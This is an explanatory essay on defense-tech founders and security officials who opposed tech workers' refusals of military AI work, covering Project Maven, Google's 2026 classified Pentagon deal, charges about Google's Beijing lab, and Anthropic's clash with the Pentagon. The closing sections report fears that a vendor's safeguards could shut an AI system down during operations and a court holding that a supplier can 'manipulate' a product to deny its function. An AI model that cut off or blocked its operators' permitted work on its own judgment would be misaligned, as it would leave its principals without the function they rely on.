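# Defense-Tech Founders and Security Officials Against Tech Workers' Refusal of Military Work

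## What tech workers refused to build, from Project Maven to 2026

In 2018, Google employees pressured the company into leaving Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to find objects in drone video. This remains the best-known success of employee activism in the technology industry, meaning organized pressure by staff, such as petitions, open letters and resignations, to change which contracts their employer accepts. Founders of military suppliers and senior security figures were alarmed, and some were furious. They argued that such refusals help China, usurp the role of elected government or weaken the United States. The dispute returned in 2026 over far more capable AI, and this time Google's management did not give in.

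Five critics matter most here. Peter Thiel, an investor, co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and Alex Karp is its chief executive. Palmer Luckey sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook and then co-founded Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and defense. Robert Work started Project Maven as deputy defense secretary. Palantir and Anduril are the leading companies in "defense tech", the newer, venture-funded businesses that sell software and weapons to the military, so Thiel, Karp and Luckey had money at stake in the argument.

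### Google's part in Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to get software that would help analysts work through the vast amount of footage its roughly 1,100 drones recorded. According to The Intercept (2018), the purpose was to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a share of the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, an arrangement that kept Google's name out of view.

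An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept for *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes the core technology as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" of certain kinds of object. The software had to locate an object in the picture, classify it, for example as a vehicle or building, and follow it as it moved. A human analyst then reviewed what the software had flagged. The timeline fits poorly with Google's claim to its staff that it was only supplying open-source software, which the military could have used without Google's help. A Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and engineers continued to work with the military to adapt it, including its user interface.

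Management also played down the money. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, the sales team put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the program's budget to reach $250 million a year. The team also linked Maven to a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over a decade. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's head scientist, warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media".

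### The revolt of 2018

Word of the project spread inside Google in late February 2018, and Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March. Greene assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees answered with a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, demanding that Google cancel the project immediately and that it adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full letter.

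Accounts of the petition's size differ mainly because it kept growing. It had more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April (The Washington Times, 2018). Gizmodo (2018) counted nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) reported more than 4,000 on 16 May. TechSpot's 2026 retrospective gives more than 4,600, which appears to be the final tally. About a dozen employees had resigned by mid-May (TechSpot puts the eventual number at 13 or more), and over 700 academics signed their own letter of support.

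Google's executives defended Maven for roughly three months and held sessions where staff could hear speakers on both sides. On 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the contract. She explained that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. That explanation concerns Google's reputation and does not show whether any executive had come to agree with the petitioners.

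Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. City A.M.'s *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* reproduced their list of applications that the company would not pursue, which included weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. AFP's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported Pichai's statement that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

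This was much less than the employees had asked for. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, immediately noticed the loose wording. The problem was the phrase "principal purpose". The main purpose of software that spots vehicles in drone footage is arguably analysis, so a second Maven might have passed the test.

Google stayed on the project until the contract ran out in March 2019. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, then told staff that another, unnamed technology company would take over and run some of the work on ordinary Google cloud servers. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google's own ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor. The work passed to Palantir, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, and the Pentagon has since made Palantir's version of Maven a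 core military system with multi-year funding. Palantir is also the company of two of the fiercest critics of the workers' refusal.

### The employees' reasons

The signatories mainly argued that image analysis could lead to killing. They accepted Greene's assurance that Google's code would not steer an aircraft or release a missile, but wrote that once the technology was delivered, "it could easily be used to assist in these tasks". Analysts look for vehicles and people in drone footage partly so that someone else can decide whether to strike them, and a supplier has no say over a tool once the military owns it. Work, who attacked the signatories for their decision, did not dispute this link. Engadget reported him saying that the project "might wind up with us taking a shot", but that it might also save hundreds of lives. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether a software company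 should take part in such work.

Some of the Google employees who resigned thought that humans, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal sorting, a view compatible with many defense contracts. Others wanted the company out of military work altogether.

The signatories expected management to point out that Microsoft and Amazon were also involved in Maven, and argued that Google's "direct reach into the lives of billions of users" set it apart. Researchers who backed them, in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2018), warned of an alliance between companies holding personal data from across the globe and "one country's military". Peter Asaro, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, asked whether a global company should use its technology to bolster one country's military dominance. This concern is strongest for users outside the United States, who have no vote on what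 the Pentagon does. It applied less well to Maven, which worked on footage from government drones. The signatories claimed that users would stop trusting Google and engineers would stop wanting to join it, but they did not allege that it had handed over anyone's search history or email.

The last argument was about the engineers' own responsibility. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," the signatories wrote. Someone who improves a system, knowing what its buyer is likely to do with it, shares responsibility for the result even if another person gives the order. One of the employees who resigned made a more modest claim to Gizmodo, saying that Google's decisions were not theirs but that they felt responsible for objecting when they saw something wrong. Refusing has foreseeable results too. Google's spokesperson said the technology was "intended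 to save lives", and if better image analysis spares civilians, withholding it leaves more of them at risk. The petitioners did not address that possibility in their letter.

### Google's return to military work

Google began rebuilding its defense business within a few years. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote the post announcing the change and cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

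That July, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". By March 2026 Google had opened its Gemini AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million, though only for unclassified tasks such as summarizing meetings and building budgets.

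The next step, classified work, set off the new revolt. On 27 April 2026 Pichai received a letter from more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, which Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) first reported. They argued, as the Maven petitioners had not needed to, that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on classified networks. These networks are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the public internet, so Google's staff cannot see what users ask the model, what it answers or what anyone does with the answer. Even if a contract set strict limits, Google would have to trust the Pentagon to follow them. The only guarantee, the employees wrote, was "to reject any classified workloads". Quartz (2026) noted that they also asked Google to disclose its existing defense contracts and set up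 an ethics board with employees on it.

Google signed anyway, and news of the deal broke the same week. The Pentagon may use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Such terms, known as "all lawful purposes" clauses, let the buyer do anything the law allows, without further limits from the supplier. The agreement says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use that the government wants. IBTimes UK reported in *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* that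 the Pentagon has maintained it will not use AI for fully autonomous weapons or large-scale domestic spying.

Management replied to the staff with a memo saying that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. In January, Hassabis had told a DeepMind meeting that it made sense to support democratically elected governments in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. On 1 May the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

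Resignations followed over several months. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced his departure in June, telling colleagues that he was a pacifist and would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare, Business Today (2026) reported. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, quit in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, she told Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left the same month, objecting that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's reporting, also carries a Google spokesperson's response that the company reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent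 process, under its AI Principles, and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns. Google was still defending the contract and had conceded none of the letter's demands.

### Why the workers had less leverage

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, blames the job market first. Layoffs and cost-cutting have made staff easier to replace, and executives hope that AI may do some of the engineers' work. She told Fortune that tech workers were also never well organized, because employers had treated them well enough that few saw the need. Google also learned from 2018 and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, where a petition could spread. A DeepMind researcher told the magazine that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal because management had never clearly announced it.

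Fear probably plays a part as well. In April 2024 Google fired some employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government (Fortune, 2024). A third of those who signed the 2026 letter asked to remain anonymous.

These explanations are plausible, but they come largely from the protesters' side, and nobody has separated their effects. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, compared with more than 4,600 for the Maven petition. Weak organization and fear would produce such a drop, but so would employees coming to see military work as normal or necessary, and signature counts cannot distinguish the two. Even *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, an In These Times investigation sympathetic to the protesters, puts them at a small fraction of the workforce.

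The commercial calculation has changed more visibly. In 2018 Maven was a small contract that caused Google great embarrassment. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for a single autonomous-warfare group, and Google's main rivals have accepted similar terms, so Google would lose more money by refusing and draws less notice by accepting. Its executives had also just seen Anthropic refuse the "all lawful purposes" clause, after which the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered Pentagon contractors to stop using its products.

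## The charge that Google helped China while refusing the Pentagon

Google announced an AI research center in Beijing less than six months before it gave up Maven. Critics soon linked the two decisions and accused the company of helping China's army while refusing to help the American military. Robert Work made the charge within weeks, Pentagon leaders repeated it in the Senate in 2019, and Peter Thiel went further and spoke of treason. The evidence hardly changed as the charge grew much harsher.

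### Work's complaint

Work spoke at a technology conference in Washington on 26 June 2018, about a year after leaving the Pentagon. He was dismayed that Google had balked at Maven. According to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?*, he called it "the absolutely least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could have asked for, since it only meant teaching software to look for things on video. The military badly needed the help, because 21 analysts working full-time on a single sensor system got through about 15 percent of its footage.

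Work argued that Maven might lead to strikes but might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians from attack. He used the figure as an illustration and offered no estimate behind it. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reported that other speakers at the conference doubted that anyone could count lives this way. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher, thought that "lives saved" obscured the later effects of a technology, which might also spread to other countries. Christina Monaco, of the Pentagon's own imagery agency, asked how many lives one saves by avoiding an action.

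Work also said that the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard to themselves". Economists use "moral hazard" for cases where people take more risks because someone else will bear the losses. Work partly meant something similar, that engineers who refuse keep their consciences clear while soldiers and civilians elsewhere face the added danger. But by "to themselves" he seems mostly to have been warning the employees that they could share the blame for deaths they might have prevented. The strength of this objection depends on how easily the Pentagon could replace Google. Other companies took over the work, so any additional deaths would have resulted from delay or from worse software in the meantime.

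Work then brought up Google's center in Beijing. China's policy of military-civil fusion links civilian research and industry to the armed forces, so he concluded that China's military would use "anything that's going on in that center". He said he had not heard the same employees complain about that. He was accusing them of naivety and a double standard. Breaking Defense described the help to China that he had in mind as indirect and inadvertent.

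Work had recently joined the board of advisers of Govini, a big-data company. Govini's founder, Eric Gillespie, said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the Pentagon, and that venture investors regarded government customers as "the kiss of death". According to Breaking Defense, the main barrier was bureaucracy, not ethics. If so, employee protests were only a small part of why the Pentagon had difficulty getting AI.

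### The Senate hearing of March 2019

General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer, criticized Google at a security forum in Halifax in November 2018, according to Task & Purpose. On 14 March 2019 he appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee with Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary. Shanahan's written testimony mentioned "some U.S. companies" that had ethical concerns about the Pentagon but still worked in China. *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD* (Doubleday, 2019) reports that Shanahan named Google when asked about the line.

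Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked Shanahan to confirm that Google was "refusing to work with the Department of Defense" while its work in China at least indirectly benefited the Chinese government. "I haven't heard the word refuse," Shanahan replied, "but there's a lack of willingness to support DOD programs." He was right to be careful, because Google's Maven contract was only then expiring and the company had other Pentagon work.

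Dunford was less careful. Senator Josh Hawley's office published a transcript of their exchange in a press release headlined *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019). Hawley asked about the Chinese government, and Dunford agreed with "exactly the point that you made" but answered about the Chinese military. He then rejected "indirect" as too weak and spoke of "more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military". In the exchange, he did not name any technology that had been transferred.

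Shanahan explained the mechanism to Hawley, saying that state-owned businesses, which accounted for $5 trillion of China's economy, shared their technology with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He said there was a "direct pipeline" from civilian to military use, in addition to the theft of American technology. A week later Dunford explained himself at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*, he wanted companies to consider the "second and third order effects" of their ventures in China, which would help an authoritarian government control its people and let its military take advantage of American technology. Such effects are indirect in the ordinary sense of the word, so his explanation fits "indirect," the term he had dropped, better than the one he replaced it with.

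Google's spokesperson denied working with the Chinese military and listed cybersecurity, recruiting and health care among the company's projects for the US government. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military innovation at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), told IEEE Spectrum that there was no definitive evidence in open sources of a direct benefit to Chinese military technology. She did see a real risk, because Google's current and potential partners included Tsinghua and Fudan, universities committed to military-civil fusion, and the company's presence could help China acquire technology and train talent. But Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also ran research centers in China, and she thought the same concerns applied to other companies. Google drew more anger because it had also turned down military work at home.

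President Donald Trump, then in his first term, tweeted that Google was helping China's military but not America's. After meeting Sundar Pichai on 27 March, he said Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military, not the Chinese Military".

### Thiel's three questions

Thiel revived the charge on 14 July 2019, in the opening speech of the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here’s What He Doesn’t Get* reports that he asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's "Manhattan Project for AI", meaning its laboratory DeepMind, and whether senior managers believed that Chinese spies had thoroughly infiltrated the company. He then asked whether that belief explained what he called their "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with China's armed forces but not with America's. On this theory, Google's managers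 were openly letting China have the technology because they expected spies to steal it anyway. He said the FBI and the CIA should ask these questions "in a not excessively gentle manner", a phrase that Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's ‘Seemingly Treasonous’ Acts* also quoted.

Thiel's accusation differed from the Pentagon's. Work and Dunford had said that the Chinese military would benefit from what Google did in China, while Thiel said that Google had decided to work with that military, and gave a motive. Government Executive found no evidence for the premises of at least two of his questions, and pointed out that DeepMind worked for neither country's armed forces. Thiel presented no evidence of infiltration, and avoided asserting it by asking questions. Nothing he described was treason, either. The US Constitution limits the crime to waging war on the country or giving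 aid and comfort to its enemies, and running a research lab in a country with which the United States is at peace is neither.

Google called the allegations baseless and repeated that it did not work with the Chinese military (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). That week, Karan Bhatia, its vice president of public policy, told a Senate committee that the company had ended Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine it had been developing for China (Harding, 2019, *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*). He also said Google saw "no evidence" of Chinese spies in its ranks.

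In a tweet on 16 July, Trump called Thiel a "great and brilliant guy" and promised that his administration would take a look. Eight days later Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary, said on television that he and the president "did diligence on this issue" and knew of no work with the Chinese government that raised concerns. *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat* (Hendel, 2019) reports that he called Google's work in China "very minimal" and said it was limited to open-source projects. According to Engadget's *White House*, he also noted that Google was still working with the Defense Department. Two days later, Trump tweeted that there "may or may not be" national security concerns about Google and China.

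Mnuchin's statement does not prove much. He described no investigation, and he and Trump had met Pichai, Google's chief executive, that same week, so their confidence may have rested largely on what Pichai told them. Still, the government had looked at a charge its president was eager to believe, with all its intelligence agencies available to help, and its Treasury secretary reported nothing to support it.

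### The argument of the New York Times essay

On 1 August Thiel published a fuller version in The New York Times, as *Good for Google, Bad for America*. The essay is more serious than the speech, because its main argument does not need spies. In outline:

1. AI is a military technology, whatever civilian uses it also has.
2. Research done in China reaches the Chinese army.
3. Google opened an AI lab in China and ended an AI contract with the Pentagon.
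4. Google's talk of benefits without borders is therefore an evasion of its duty to the United States.

Thiel was largely right about the military value of AI. Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant* quotes him describing mundane tools such as computer vision and data analysis as "valuable to any army". He called AI a "dual use" technology, one with both civilian and military applications. The Google petitioners had relied on the same fact to argue that Google should keep such tools from the Pentagon, while Thiel concluded that it should keep them from China.

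But if all AI counts as military, a lab in Beijing is only a small part of the problem. Fei-Fei Li of Google's cloud division announced the center in *Opening the Google AI China Center* (Li, 2017), saying that it would do basic research, publish its work and sponsor conferences. Chinese officers can read a published paper whether its authors work in Beijing or California. A local lab does add trained people, unpublished know-how and contact with Chinese universities, but those contributions are much harder to trace to a weapon.

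### Does civilian research reach China's army?

Thiel claimed that military-civil fusion "mandates that all research done in China be shared" with the PLA. Kania and Lorand Laskai checked this in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) and found no such obligation. The 2017 amendment at issue changed the Communist Party's constitution, which binds party members, not the national one. It lists fusion among seven strategies for party officials to pursue, including rural revitalization and sustainable development. The national legislature had been considering a law to promote fusion since 2012 but had not passed one when they wrote.

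Other Chinese laws come closer to what Thiel described. The 2017 National Intelligence Law lets the government order any organization to hand over information and technology, the Los Angeles Times (2019) noted. Kania and Laskai thought these security laws were too vague to support systematic transfers, but they did not find this very reassuring, because the party-state can force a company to give up a technology without any law. They argued that it rarely does so because it cannot run a defense industry by confiscation, since a modern weapon needs thousands of willing suppliers. Companies also resist. When regulators demanded data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it stalled and then delivered the data printed on paper.

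The CNAS brief suggests that the fusion was far from complete. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defense work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Companies with foreign investors could not obtain the licenses needed for full participation, so a Google lab was unlikely to become a formal military supplier. Chinese analysts regarded the United States as the country where civilian and military technology were most closely integrated.

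The case against Thiel is weaker on universities. Several hundred receive military funding, train military students or do defense research, according to CNAS, and Tsinghua conducts classified work. Kania and Laskai also wrote in Defense One (2021) that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and covertly passed it to the military. An American company that works with such partners cannot be sure where its research will end up. Thiel quoted a former defense secretary, Ash Carter, making roughly this point, that people who work in China cannot tell whether their project is for the military. This uncertainty justifies caution about partners, but the claim that research might reach the military is much weaker than the claim that sharing it is mandatory.

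Later evidence gave Thiel somewhat more support. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her testimony to a congressional commission, Kania (2023) judged that China's effort was probably on track to exceed comparable American programs in scope and scale. She still thought forced transfers were feasible but unlikely to work as a system, and that China relied mainly on incentives.

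Two years later, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied who sells AI to the PLA. They collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, used language models to extract the winners, and examined the 338 organizations that had won at least two. Close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were traditional suppliers, either state-owned enterprises or defense-linked research institutes.

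These results do not contradict the 2 percent estimate, which is a share of all private high-tech companies. McFaul and colleagues counted private companies among the military's regular AI suppliers, and a small minority of a huge sector can make up most of those suppliers. The study leaves out classified contracts and relies on what companies disclose about their owners. But it does show that the Chinese military buys widely from civilian companies, which compete for its contracts. The military would have less need to hold tenders for research if it were entitled to all the research in the country.

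In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies supporting the PLA, Asia Times reported. This makes Work's warning that civilian AI in China may serve its army look stronger than it did in 2018. But his claim that "anything" done in Google's center would serve the army remains unsupported, as does Thiel's version of the claim, which is based on Chinese law.

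### The lab, the contract and loyalty

Google did open a lab in Beijing and leave Maven, but the two decisions had little to do with each other. Google was already working on Maven when it announced the lab in December 2017, so for more than a year it was pursuing AI in both countries. Management chose to open the lab, while employees forced the company to leave Maven. Google staff also protested against Dragonfly, the company's search engine project for China, and Jack Poulson, a researcher, resigned over it. That does not fully answer Work, who had asked about the AI center, but it counts against the idea that Google's protesters objected only to work for their own government.

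Google later added a note to Li's announcement saying that it had disbanded the Beijing center after two years, which would have been in 2019, and that it does no AI research in China. Google gave no reason in the note. In their speeches, Work, Dunford and Thiel did not cite any result from the center that the PLA had used.

The lab's closure also shows how little the China comparison could settle about Maven. Google had removed the supposed double standard without returning to the drone project, which should have satisfied anyone who objected only to the inconsistency. Critics who wanted Google's engineers to work for the Pentagon could no longer cite the double standard, and still needed a reason why the engineers should do so. Microsoft, by contrast, did research in China and worked on Maven, and Thiel's argument about Chinese research would apply equally to its Beijing lab.

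Thiel's reason was loyalty. He asked how Google could speak of "borderless" benefits while working with a country whose censorship had put a border on the internet. He wrote that what Silicon Valley calls cosmopolitanism was really "an extreme strain of parochialism", the outlook of a fortunate enclave that was incurious about everyone else. His criticism of "borderless" benefits was fair, because Li had written that "the science of AI has no borders" and China had blocked its people from using much of what Google offered.

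People can reject this outlook and still refuse a military contract. Kara Frederick, a CNAS analyst who agreed that companies should reexamine their Chinese partnerships, still told the Los Angeles Times that being able to resist what the government asks was "the most American thing I can think of". Poulson claimed a civilian's right not to contribute to any weapons system. Doherty (2019), writing from the libertarian right in *Peter Thiel Explains the New 'National Conservatism'*, objected that talk of the national interest often disguises the interests of whoever can get the government's help.

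Thiel had a better point, which he did not emphasize, about the imbalance between the two countries. A worker at a large technology company in Beijing told the newspaper that association with the government was "somehow more honorable" in China, while Americans tried to avoid it. Another Chinese worker said that most young people in the industry were not in a position to think about their employer's ethics. Two interviews are weak evidence about millions of engineers, and Kania noted that many Chinese companies were not keen on military work either. But if Chinese engineers seldom refuse military work and American engineers often do, the Pentagon is at a disadvantage whether or not Google has a lab in Beijing.

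### What Thiel stood to gain

Thiel had more than one financial interest in the dispute. He co-founded and chaired Palantir, which had a lucrative Pentagon contract and later took over Google's work on Maven. He also sat on the board of Facebook, Google's main rival in online advertising, though he had sold most of his Facebook shares in 2017. The Times at first described him only as "an entrepreneur and investor" and added his Palantir and Facebook roles after publication, as Gizmodo reported. Gizmodo disclosed its own grievance against Thiel, who had secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted its former parent company.

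Thiel also had political allies in the affair. He had given $1.25 million in support of Trump's 2016 campaign and had donated to Hawley, the senator who questioned Dunford. He had also held a lot of DeepMind stock before Google bought the company, according to a tweet by the reporter Sam Shead that The Western Journal reproduced. That stake gave him some knowledge of the laboratory he was accusing, but it ended with the sale, so it is a weaker reason to suspect his motives than his ties to Palantir or Facebook.

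Thiel's stakes in a rival of Google and a military contractor do not show that he was wrong. Dunford made a similar complaint without a stake in Palantir, and Kania, who rejected the legal claim, confirmed that partnerships in China carried risks. Readers do not have to trust Thiel to check what the Chinese party constitution requires or whether Google opened a lab. But he gave his audience nothing to check when he suggested that spies had infiltrated Google, so they had to rely on his word, and his stakes were good reasons to doubt it.

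## The claim that elected governments, not engineers, should decide

Alex Karp argued against refusing military work on the grounds that voters choose the people who decide when and how the country uses force. If a technology company withholds its products because it dislikes those decisions, he said, a few unelected people overrule everyone else's representatives. This argument does not depend on claims about Chinese spies or Chinese law. Palmer Luckey made much the same argument in 2026. By then the company refusing was Anthropic, and its chief executive had himself decided what to refuse.

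### Karp's argument from 2019 to 2026

In a January 2019 interview from Davos, Karp called the refusal of defense work "borderline craven" and a "loser position" that the average person could not understand, according to CNBC's *Palantir CEO rips his Silicon Valley peers* (2019). He said Silicon Valley was creating "micro-communities that break the consensus of larger society".

That September, Karp made the democratic argument in an essay for The Washington Post. He blamed the executives who gave in to Google employees' objections to Maven, but did not mind that the employees had objected ("no problem there"). "The U.S. Marine serves; the Silicon Valley executives walk," he wrote. He wanted such decisions made "by elected representatives and judges, not by unelected engineers".

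Karp was also defending his own company. Every week or so, protesters rallied outside Palantir's office over its software for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. He answered that immigration was a problem for politicians and courts to solve, and that he did not think he should have the authority to settle it.

"No company should have to work for the government," Karp conceded in the essay, but he objected to companies that accept lucrative military or police contracts while "stiff-arming the government". He also conceded that no leader should knowingly let a customer use a product illegally, which "requires taking a stand".

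When Palantir listed its shares in 2020, Karp repeated the argument in a letter to prospective investors. He wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers might know more than most people about software, but not about how to organize a society. He advised investors who disliked Palantir's work to "pick a different company", and in 2023 he gave unhappy employees the same advice (Gordon, *Palantir's CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers*, 2023). When reports first appeared that Palantir had replaced Google on Maven, Karp would not confirm them but said he would "be very proud" if they were true (Feuer, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company's relationship with government agencies*, 2020).

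In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, Karp shifted his emphasis from the government's authority to what Silicon Valley owes the country. Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X in April 2026. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, the company argued that Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt" because government partnerships made the software industry possible. It also argued that Silicon Valley should build AI weapons, since America's adversaries will not stop for "theatrical debates" about them, and that the country should consider replacing its all-volunteer force with universal service so that everyone shares the risk of war. In another point, quoted on the blog antovale04, Palantir wrote that a Marine who wants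 a better rifle should get one, and applied the same rule to software.

The book's claim is harder to defend than the essay's. In 2019 Karp accepted that companies could stay out of government work, but in 2025 he blamed them for doing so. The two positions are compatible if the debt is only moral, but then someone has to say what it covers. A debt that covers any weapon for any war has no limit, but if the debt depends on the cause, engineers have to judge the cause, which Karp had told them to leave to elected officials.

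### Anthropic's two limits

Google's managers had wanted Maven, but their staff had not. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, management sought military work and set limits on it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where the military used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Much of this work went through Palantir, Anthropic's partner since 2024.

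Anthropic's contracts ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei (2026) explained both exclusions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He thought autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense but considered current models too unreliable to run them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

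On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the raid had used Claude. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations beyond routine technical matters. Michael took the question as a threat. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he feared that a safeguard might shut the software down during the next raid, and he told the *All-In* podcast that the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they saw how dependent they had become.

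That month Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called such language highly unusual. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous, while the second implied it was indispensable. He refused on 26 February, but acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose other contractors and promised to help with a handover.

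President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, and within hours OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause but published its own limits, including no mass domestic surveillance and no directing of autonomous weapons. *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that OpenAI would enforce these limits by supplying the model only through the cloud and running its own software to detect forbidden uses. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, still resigned, saying that these lines "deserved more deliberation than they got". xAI also signed a deal with the Pentagon.

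According to OpenAI, the Pentagon accepted from it roughly the terms it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Luckey partly agreed, telling Axios in *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) that somebody could probably have won equivalent policies by "talking about it in exactly the right way". If he is right, the dispute was largely about personalities, though both sides described it as one of principle.

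### The court cases

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company has so far won one case and lost the other. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, finding it "illegal and baseless" and an act of unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

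The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. A 2018 procurement law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that a supplier can do this even with good intentions. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch", but the judges answered that it reshapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use an old version forever. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public views on AI safety.

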